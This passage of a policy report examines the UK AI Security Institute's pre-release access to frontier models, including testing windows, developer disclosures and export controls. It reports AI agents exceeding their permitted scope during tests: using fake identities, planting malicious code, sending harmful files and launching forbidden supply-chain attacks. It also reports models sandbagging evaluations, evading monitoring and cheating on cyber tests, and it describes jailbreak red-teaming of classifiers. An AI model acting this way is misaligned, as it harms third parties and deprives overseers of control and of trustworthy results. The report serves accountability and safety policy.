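But AISI would still be advising the government that enforces the rules. Developers would soon treat it as the regulator's informant if it passed on everything it heard, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator would need its own evidence and specialists. Parliament would have to write a rule about what AISI may share, and other industries offer some evidence on whether people would trust such a rule. A second body would also be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, said an AI regulator might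 cost more, and suggested that fees or levies on industry might pay for it.

### The government's amendment in October

Ministers did not accept either version, but in October 2026 they tabled their own amendment to the cyber bill. Accounts of it differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described an amendment of 19 October that would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith, apparently writing about the same amendment, read it as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models. She complained that Parliament would have about a day to examine it.

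If Smith is right, the government was asking for something close to a statutory access power while still defending voluntary testing. But the power she describes depends on a British customer using the model. If an energy company or data centre uses it, the developer could count as a critical supplier and so come under the bill. An unreleased model has no such customers, so it is not clear that the power would cover it. A month later, the Commons committee still considered model access a gap.

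Burnham came closest to answering the committee at the end of November, when he proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. 10 Downing Street added that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The committee had also wanted ministers to pursue cooperation on model access through the G20, but had warned them not to let the search for an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

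## How much access developers have given voluntarily

Defenders of voluntary testing say it gives AISI deep access and makes developers candid with it. AISI and the companies have published a good deal about the depth of that access. Candour is harder to check, because when a developer's scientist mentions a worry to a tester, outsiders learn of it only if one of the two discloses it.

### What each kind of access adds

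If a tester at AISI has only the public version of a new model, she can find out how much it could help a paying customer break into a company's network, including whether some trick gets round its refusals. If every trick she tries fails, she cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or is refusing to use it. Her test also comes after release, when attackers can already buy the product.

If the developer gives a tester an early version of a model before release, it can still fix the problems the tester finds, and the tester can check the fixes in the next version. But the test results may not hold for the version that customers eventually get.

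To measure a model's ability, a tester needs a version with its safeguards switched off. Developers can turn off the classifiers but leave the refusal training in place, in which case the model may still decline some tasks and score below its real ability. Or they can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse.

Testing safeguards goes faster if the developer explains how they work. Without that help, a tester sees only that an attack failed. If she can also see the score a classifier gave her message, she learns how close the attack came and can adjust the next one. Design documents help her judge whether a successful attack exploits a small bug or a fault in the whole approach. Her results then show what a well-informed attacker could do, while an attacker without this information would usually need longer.

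Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can help a tester tell whether a model failed on purpose or noticed it was being tested. A score alone can mislead. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. But reasoning text is becoming weaker evidence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, acknowledges that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

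The kinds of access described so far show how a model behaves in the tests that the tester thought to run. She can learn about tests she did not think of from internal documents and conversations with staff, where candour matters most. An engineer, for example, may remember an odd result from halfway through training, or an accident that the company never published.

Finally, a developer could give AISI the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. AISI could then run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot watch, and train it further to see whether its safeguards survive. It can already do this with models whose developers publish the weights. In October 2026, it reported that filtering the training data worked as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that the protection would not necessarily survive further training. A thief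 would want to steal the weights more than anything else, so a government that held them would have to guard them as carefully as the developer does.

Developers do not have to grant these kinds of access in order. A company might explain its safeguards in detail and never let AISI read the model's reasoning.

### Early versions in 2024

AISI had begun to test unreleased models by February 2024, according to its third progress report. It later published two evaluations that it had carried out with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The first, on 19 November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1. AISI described both as pre-deployment evaluations, so each company had given a foreign government an early version of its model.

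The companies probably risked less by giving access voluntarily in 2024 than they would now. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, so testers in 2024 were unlikely to find an ability alarming enough to delay a launch. Anthropic, at least, continued to share early versions as its models improved. In November 2025, AISI described testing a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it might act against its operators' intentions.

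### The safeguard work of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI published accounts of their work together. Anthropic's is the most detailed so far of what a developer has given AISI. Anthropic let AISI and CAISI test several early versions of its classifiers, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models' release. Testers could use the models at every stage of protection, from no safeguards to full safeguards, and also had helpful-only versions. This allowed them to develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences.

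Anthropic also gave the testers the design of its safeguards, direct access to classifier scores, the detailed rules on what the model must refuse, and a list of weaknesses it already knew about. The two sides were in touch daily during critical phases of the work.

The government testers found several ways to get harmful requests past the classifiers. One attack worked across many kinds of request, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to block it and related attacks. It also patched other flaws and improved its detection of disguised requests, and it was still using one recent finding to strengthen its defences when it published. Anthropic gave no success rates and did not separate AISI's discoveries from CAISI's, so outsiders cannot tell how much each agency contributed.

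OpenAI published a success rate for an attack developed by CAISI, its American testing partner. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later found two new vulnerabilities in the released version. It first thought them useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After more analysis, it found a way to combine them with another kind of attack. The combination succeeded about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the user's session. This shows the value of early and sustained access, because a team that stopped at its first conclusion would have reported the flaws as harmless. OpenAI also described joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, the kind of work AISI did on GPT-5.

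The AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that both companies had provided "in-depth model access". But the three accounts appeared together, and AISI's was mainly an introduction to the other two, so they should not count as three independent sources. The most persuasive evidence is Anthropic's admission that outsiders had forced it to redesign its defences, because a company would be unlikely to invent that.

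AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, draws on two years of tests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Its testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safety rules across many requests. The time they needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, though safeguards still varied widely in quality between systems.

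It is unclear how much, if any, of that improvement is due to AISI. Developers also employ their own attackers and pay members of the public who report flaws, and nobody has compared models that AISI tested with similar models that it did not. Developers have made AISI's work slower but have not stopped it from finding jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

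### Mythos Preview

AISI's best-known capability test was of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026. One of the two kinds of exercise AISI used was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

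The other exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, which concerned industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office systems that came first.

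The simulated company had no staff defending it and few of the usual protective tools. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way into the network. But AISI also capped how much computing the model could use, and performance was still rising at the cap, so the scores may understate what a patient attacker could do.

AISI did not say in its account which version of Mythos Preview it had or which safeguards were on. A fully protected model might have refused to attack anything, so AISI probably had at least some protections removed, but that is a guess. It also did not report any change Anthropic made in response. Anthropic decided to withhold the model before AISI published its results. The company may have seen them earlier, but nothing published so far shows that they influenced the decision.

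Ministers have also given little detail. One minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release, and that this access had helped to identify risks in advance. According to Westminster Brief's record of the opening answer, the minister did not say what the risks were or what Anthropic did about them.

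### The incident of July 2026

The unauthorised actions AISI recorded during tests that July showed that deep access can endanger people outside the laboratory. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can disable developers' cyber classifiers for such tests because it is "a trusted testing partner".

The agent that used fake identities was trying to get its malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. The agent also tried to send harmful files to strangers. Another agent left public messages and usable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and some of them used these. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

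The activity began on 25 July and continued intermittently until 28 July, when a security alert led AISI's staff to stop the tests. The team had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for weaker models and admitted that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, which led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That mistake does not fully explain the activity, because in other runs an agent broke the limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

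AISI promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and said it intended to have METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, review the incident. It published two follow-ups in October. The first, on 1 October, described the security changes AISI had made and the work that remained. The second, on 23 October, examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and what this implied for overseeing such models.

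A statutory regulator with the same access would face the same risk, so the incident is not an argument for either side. It gives developers a legitimate reason to hesitate before switching off their safeguards for anyone, and it means AISI has to be good at containing models as well as testing them.

### Astra with its classifiers off

In its next major published test, AISI looked for the same kind of behaviour, this time in a simulation. It tested GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off before OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and published the results on 28 September. The researchers set Astra a security task and checked whether it attacked targets outside the permitted area. They were looking in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

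Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and an older model, GPT-5.5, in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and sometimes treated an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment as approval.

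Astra completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, although OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra would do better. OpenAI wrote in the system card that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

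Both results can be correct, because OpenAI looked at everyday programming work, while AISI gave the model a hacking task and removed a layer of protection that customers' versions have. In an update on 9 September, OpenAI cautioned that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings. AISI said its main limitation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Even with that doubt, this is the clearest published case in which the public learned something from deep access that the developer's own tests had not shown.

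The test also shows that AISI could read at least some of Astra's reasoning. Help Net Security reported that Astra sometimes treated the automatic reply as approval even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. From the model's actions alone, this might have looked like a simple misunderstanding. It is unclear whether AISI had the full reasoning or a summary.

It is harder to tell what OpenAI changed as a result. It launched Astra with a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. But OpenAI attributed the launch safeguards to its experience of using Astra inside the company, so they are not good evidence that AISI's findings led to a fix. GPT-5 is a stronger case for cooperation, because flaws were reportedly found and fixed before launch.

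OpenAI continued to give AISI access after AISI published these unflattering results. On 1 December AISI reported on a harder exercise, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. It tested GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI disabled internet access throughout.

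The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Prices this low suggest that money would not stop many attackers who obtained such a model without its safeguards. But a set-up mistake had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and no security team was there to respond to them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but told organisations to reassess the risk.

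### What AISI has not said it received

Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI early versions of models, models with safeguards off, details of how the safeguards work, and some of the models' reasoning. AISI has also had limited access to the companies' internal systems. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that developers use internally to watch their own models. Ordinary customers cannot test these monitors. This access is much deeper than the Ada Lovelace Institute described in 2024.

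Large gaps in access remain. In May 2026, AISI's researchers still did not receive information about how models were trained. Without it, a tester can find that a model behaves dangerously but may be unable to tell whether its data or its training caused the behaviour, or whether the next model will inherit it. None of the accounts of AISI's tests mentions access to a closed model's weights. Developers may be growing more protective of weights. OpenAI, for example, now encrypts the saved copies of Astra and limits who can reach them. AISI could in principle do some of the work that access to weights would allow on a developer's own computers, if the developer agreed to further training there.

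The evidence also comes mostly from two companies. AISI announced a closer research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. In October, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. His statement shows that Google cooperated, but not which versions it provided or what it explained about them. Generous access to one model also doesn't guarantee access to the next. Anthropic, whose account from 2025 is the fullest, later kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

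AISI may have received more access than anyone has disclosed. The New York Times reported that it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies, so a developer missing from the public accounts may still have given access. But undisclosed access cannot persuade anyone who is not already inclined to take ministers' word that developers are cooperating.

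The best evidence of developers' candour is the list of known weaknesses that Anthropic gave its government testers. A company that wanted only a flattering result would have left the testers to find those weaknesses themselves. But Anthropic did not say whether it offered the list or AISI asked for it, and the list concerned safeguards that both sides had already agreed to test. The evidence would be stronger if a developer had volunteered bad news on a subject that AISI had not raised.

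The events of July 2026 came close to testing the claim that developers confide in a partner. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins on 30 July. AISI had been running Mythos 5 with open internet access from 25 to 28 July, and a private warning before then might have led it to close the connection. AISI mentioned no such warning in its report on the incident, and wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour so severe. Anthropic may not have known in time, since it began reviewing its past tests only after OpenAI reported a breach. If it did know and didn't tell AISI before the public announcement, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

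After testing Astra, AISI said that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing how a new model will behave. AISI could learn from its own incident, but for accidents inside the companies it depends on what they choose to disclose. Supporting the claim about candour would require a record of what the companies reported privately and when, but neither AISI nor the developers have published one.

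## Refusals, late access and short testing periods

Critics of voluntary access say that developers sometimes withhold models, or provide them when it suits a launch. Timing should be easier to check than candour. The release date is known, so if the developer or AISI also published the date testing began, anyone could count the days in between. That date would do much to confirm or refute the critics' claim, but developers and AISI rarely publish it.

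### The missing models of 2024

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that agreed to work with governments on testing models for the most extreme risks before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test an unreleased model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. A month later the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) repeated the report and warned that, if true, it would undermine AISI's mission.

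The Ada Lovelace Institute gave a similar count that May, but it relied on recent press coverage, so it is probably not independent confirmation. But the AI Security Institute's own account from 2024 is compatible with Politico's. In it, the AI Security Institute mentioned tests on one frontier model before deployment and "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley.

The committee seems not to have known whether a company that had "yet to" give access had refused to do so. It wanted to know which developers, if any, had refused and why, and whether any had declined to make a change that AISI requested. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the department did not respond when asked if AISI had tested all the models the companies had promised. The government formally replied to the committee in January 2025. The law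 firm A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the reply, including the planned legislation and AISI's future status, but does not list any refusals.

By then, the joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had appeared, and the AI Security Institute said it had carried out several pre-deployment tests in its first year. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three companies Politico named, had therefore given early access within about eight months of its report, without a law requiring them to. No similar evaluation of a Meta model appeared. When Raconteur later profiled AISI under its new name, the o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet results were still the only such performance tests it had published.

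Supporters of the trusted-partner view can fairly count this as a success, though several things changed at once. AISI was only six months old in the spring, and developers might reasonably have waited to see whether it could keep information confidential. Both published tests were joint exercises with the American institute, which may have mattered more to American companies than AISI did. Labour had also won an election promising binding rules. The early reluctance was not permanent, but it is unclear which of these changes overcame it.

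### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was the only company reported to have given early access by April 2024, but the best-documented case of late access, a year later, was also Google's.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. TIME reported that Google did not at first answer a media question about whether it had shared the model with governments for safety testing. A spokesperson later confirmed that AISI had received the model only after its release. Google did not tell TIME the date it shared the model.

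Google was also slow to publish its own safety results. It issued a model card, its usual summary of how it built and tested a model, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was only eight pages long by TIME's count, and six by that of Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document that gave details of particular tests and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Nolan reported that a longer report appeared to follow in late June.

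Google had agreed at Bletchley to testing with governments before release. At the Seoul summit it also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which, TIME reported, companies would "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks and explain whether and how outside bodies such as AISI had taken part in testing. (Nolan and TIME both date that summit to February 2024, but it took place in May.) Giving AISI the model only after launch is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley promise. It did not in itself break the Seoul commitments as TIME described them, because a company could meet those by disclosing that no government had tested its model before release. Google is more open to criticism under the Seoul commitments for publishing late and leaving AISI out.

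On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 MPs and peers to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. Nolan reported that the signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained mainly about the missing and meagre documents, and about Google's refusal to confirm whether AISI had been involved. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the exact dates of their work.

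Google told both publications that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. That was true on Google's account, but many readers would have thought it meant that AISI had tested the model before launch, and Google's other statement to TIME rules that out.

Google had given a fuller explanation on 3 April, when Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. She said that Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback, had already run safety tests on this one, and would publish a model card at the production launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had offered the model days earlier to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The parliamentarians answered that calling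 the model experimental did not release Google from its obligations once anyone could use it.

The dispute over the word "deployment" would matter in a statute too. If Parliament had required access "before deployment" but let developers decide what counted as deployment, Google could still have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as it did.

Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. TIME noted that xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool came 22 days after the product. PauseAI's British director said the group had focused on Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A late report doesn't prove that AISI got late access, and Google was the only developer to confirm both.

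### The days a test needs

The AI Security Institute explained in 2024 how long its tests take. It had begun to sort them into three tiers, which it called a work in progress and an ideal:

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out a model's full ability, new attacks and some expert testing | One to two weeks |
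| Elevated | Full expert attack, and sometimes trials of whether people perform dangerous tasks better with the model's help | Several weeks |

AISI moves up a tier when the current tier produces a worrying or surprising result. To save time, it tries to design and approve its tests and draft the report before the model arrives. A team with only five days could therefore run most of the automated tests, but it would struggle to check the results and report them to the developer before launch.

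AISI had no days to test Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March. To complete a light test by then, it would have needed access starting between 11 and 18 March. To follow that with a standard test, it would have needed access starting between 25 February and 11 March. Adding even a three-week elevated study would have meant starting by 18 February.

AISI would probably have wanted to go beyond the light test. It starts a standard test when a model seems appreciably more capable than the previous best in an area of concern. According to TIME, Google's document of 28 April reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google may only have been comparing the model with its own earlier ones, but such a result would at least have raised the question of whether a standard test was needed.

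So AISI did not test the model's hacking or weapons-related abilities before launch, or try to get past its safeguards. If it found a flaw later, Google would have had to fix a product already in use. Judging by Google's own results, the delay probably did little harm. But the public had to wait more than a month for those results and had no independent figures to compare them with.

### Eight models, one known window

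The same exercise is not possible for most other models because nobody has published the dates. The table covers eight models released or announced in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Release | First AISI access | Testing window | Final version tested? | What was published about the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | After release; date not disclosed | None before release | Not disclosed | Google's own results, which did not name AISI |
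| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Before release; date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; AISI had early versions of the classifiers | Anthropic's account of joint work on safeguards, in September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Before release; date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; AISI had early versions of the classifiers | The same account |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Before release; date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More than a dozen vulnerabilities, reportedly fixed before launch |
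| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Before release, according to a parliamentary question; date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Before release; date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; AISI had a pre-release copy | AISI's tests for signs that the model might act against its operators |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced April 2026; withheld from the public | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AISI's hacking scores, six days after the announcement |
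| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Before release; date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; AISI had the cyber classifiers off | AISI's results on forbidden attacks, 25 days after release |

The length of the pre-release testing period is known only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had none. For the other models, "before release" could mean two months or two days.

Some testing periods must have been long enough to be useful. AISI could hardly have found the flaws in GPT-5, reported them and seen OpenAI fix them in a single day. In April 2026 Narayan said that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", which also implies that developers sometimes had time to make repairs.

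The table probably makes the record look better than it was, because failed exercises are less likely than successful ones to lead to published results. If a developer sends a model two days before launch, AISI may learn too little to be worth publishing, and the attempt then leaves no public record. An outright refusal is even less likely to leave one. The rushed or unfinished tests that Charlie Maynard raised with Narayan in July 2026 may be among the failed exercises missing from the table. Narayan disputed the charge without giving the number of days.

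The column on final versions contains just as little information, so nobody outside the companies can tell how far AISI's results apply to the products customers got.

Ministers have chosen to leave these gaps. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as the MP said it had to Google's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Narayan gave much the same answer in February when asked whether AISI had assessed xAI's chatbot before launch (Narayan, 2026, *Grok*), and repeated it in March.

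AISI has a strong reason not to disclose its testing while a model is still secret, because a competitor could learn that a launch is coming. That reason is much weaker after the launch. If AISI said in September that testing had begun in July, rivals would learn only a little about how the company schedules its work. The disclosure might also embarrass a company that allowed only three days of testing, and AISI depends on that company for access to its next model. A drawback of the voluntary arrangement is therefore that AISI has a reason not to publish the facts that would show whether the arrangement works.

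### Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, a week before it disclosed its models' break-ins. The models had reached the internet because of a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment. The pause applied to unreleased models and lasted "several weeks", according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The tests had resumed by 31 August.

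It is unclear whether the pause covered AISI. AISI is an external evaluator, and the published descriptions of the pause make no exception for governments. Yet AISI was running Anthropic's Mythos 5 without its cyber classifiers from 25 to 28 July, after the pause had begun. AISI may still not have been exempt, because Anthropic had published the Mythos 5 system card in June, so the model probably fell outside a pause on unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses AISI's July tests as a separate incident. Most likely, AISI could continue testing models it already had but could not start cyber tests on new ones, though neither Anthropic nor AISI has confirmed this.

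If the pause covered AISI, it could have removed most of the testing window for any model Anthropic planned to launch in early September. AISI could have continued its other work, for example on biological weapons, because the pause applied only to cyber tests.

Anthropic had a good reason to pause external testing, since its models had just attacked other people's systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also briefly paused its own tests of unreleased models, which a company trying to avoid outside scrutiny would be less likely to do. But the external pause lasted weeks, so for part of that time Anthropic could test its models for hacking ability while outsiders could not.

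The tests resumed under new conditions. Dey reported in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that outside organisations testing models with weakened cyber safeguards must now check the security of the system first, keep the models on isolated computers with no internet access by default, and watch them throughout. Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out, ends the task and alerts a person.

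These rules are sensible, and AISI's own July tests would have broken at least two of them, because AISI had left internet access open and had no live monitoring. But Anthropic wrote the rules alone. The company being tested may have good reasons for a pause, but a voluntary arrangement lets it stop the tests, decide when they resume and set the terms. A statute could give AISI a say in such a pause, though a regulator would have taken a serious risk by forcing Anthropic to continue in late July.

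### Developers with no known agreement

AISI's closest relationships are with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had signed memoranda of understanding with all three and that AISI collaborated closely with them. The memoranda are broad statements of cooperation. Alongside AISI's research, he listed work including an Anthropic assistant for the government's website and an OpenAI project with the Ministry of Justice. The government is therefore a customer of companies whose models it tests, which might make ministers slower to complain in public if one of them hands over a model late.

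Beyond these three and Microsoft, AISI's newer partner, little is publicly known about AISI's access to developers' models. Meta, xAI, Amazon and the French company Mistral all joined the Bletchley agreement, but none has a publicly known agreement with AISI. The leading Chinese developers have no publicly known agreement with it either, and nobody has reported that AISI gets their models early. AISI can test their open-weight models without permission, but only after release, when attackers can get them too.

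The gap over xAI stands out because the company has agreed to early testing elsewhere. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that in May 2026 xAI joined Google and Microsoft in promising the US government early access to new models for national security tests. Its reasons could include federal contracts or fear of American regulation, neither of which Britain can match, but xAI evidently considers pre-release testing by a government possible.

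A company may have given AISI access without a published agreement. Westminster Brief recorded the minister's claim in May that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies, which should include xAI and Meta if he counted them as frontier companies. But "engaged with" could mean anything from a meeting to a month of tests, and in August he claimed early access to *almost* every Western frontier model, without naming the exceptions.

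Even AISI's partners do not always give it new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI would not get new models from two of its closest partners, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. These cases are poor evidence about commercial timing because the American government was blocking foreign testers that autumn.

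### Innocent delay or commercial timing

Developers often have legitimate reasons for giving testers late access. Engineers may change a model until shortly before launch, so the final version may not exist three weeks earlier. Earlier access could also lead to leaks of the model, which could be dangerous and expensive, or of the launch date, which could help a rival.

AISI has tried to remove some of these obstacles. It uses code names for each company and each pre-deployment exercise, and limits knowledge of them to named groups of staff. For models that change late, it has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the one customers will get, though it acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to define "similar enough". Late changes to a model do not explain a developer's refusal to share even a proxy.

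The innocent explanations do not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro very well. Doshi said that Google had run its safety tests before the release, so a version fit for testing existed. Google had already trusted AISI with an unreleased model in 2024, which makes a general fear of leaks less plausible. But there is no evidence that Google withheld the model because it feared what AISI would find. It gave AISI the model after the release, and its own tests did not suggest a scandal. When it announced the rollout to free users, Google wrote that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap". Google was most likely in a hurry and didn't think government testing was worth a delay.

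Haste of that kind is a commercial motive, though a less sinister one than concealment. Either can mean that nobody outside the company examines the model in time, but they call for different remedies. A company in a hurry might respond to a fixed minimum testing period, or simply to having its dates published. A company that wanted to hide something could meet a deadline and still send a harmless version, so testers would also need a right to inspect the final model and the developer's own results.

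To tell the explanations apart, someone would need to publish four dates for each model: when the developer's own safety team began its tests, when the final version was ready, when AISI received its first copy, and when the company set the launch date. Late training changes would be a good explanation for short testing periods if AISI usually received a copy within days of the company's own testers, but not if those testers had it for a month and AISI had it for two days. Across launches, testing periods that shrank whenever a rival was about to release a model would point to competition, while periods that stayed short even when no rival release was near would suggest security or habit.

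Google told TIME that it had also shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with three private testing organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but TIME did not report when they got it. If they had it before the launch on 25 March, Google let outsiders test an unreleased model but left out the government's testers. Otherwise, AISI was treated the same as the other outside testers.

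## The loss and return of access in September and October 2026

By September 2026 the White House had reportedly asked two American companies to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI's agreements with developers could not remove this obstacle. Neither government announced the request, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously. But the US government had openly cut foreigners off from two frontier models that June.

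### The export order of June

The export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone began with a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June. The licence requirement covered any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traced the order to an Amazon researcher's report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help attackers.

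On those terms AISI, a foreign government body, would have needed a licence. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations approved that day as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure, so AISI was probably not among them. The controls ended on 1 July. AISI therefore probably lost access to both models for up to 19 days, but this is an inference from the order's wording and nobody has confirmed it.

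Any loss of access in June would have come after the most important tests. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had access to both models before their release. AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July.

The legal theory behind the order mattered more than the order itself. The Commerce Department treated giving someone access to a model as an export, even if the model never leaves an American data centre. Under that theory, Washington can require a licence before a tester in London sends a prompt to a computer in California. Mondaq called the theory novel, and Reddie considered its practical application unsettled.

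By the end of June the US government was also getting early access to some new models by agreement. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between the government and developers on releases. On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, another developer said it had shown the government its next models. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

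### Mythos 5.1 and the letter to Liam Byrne

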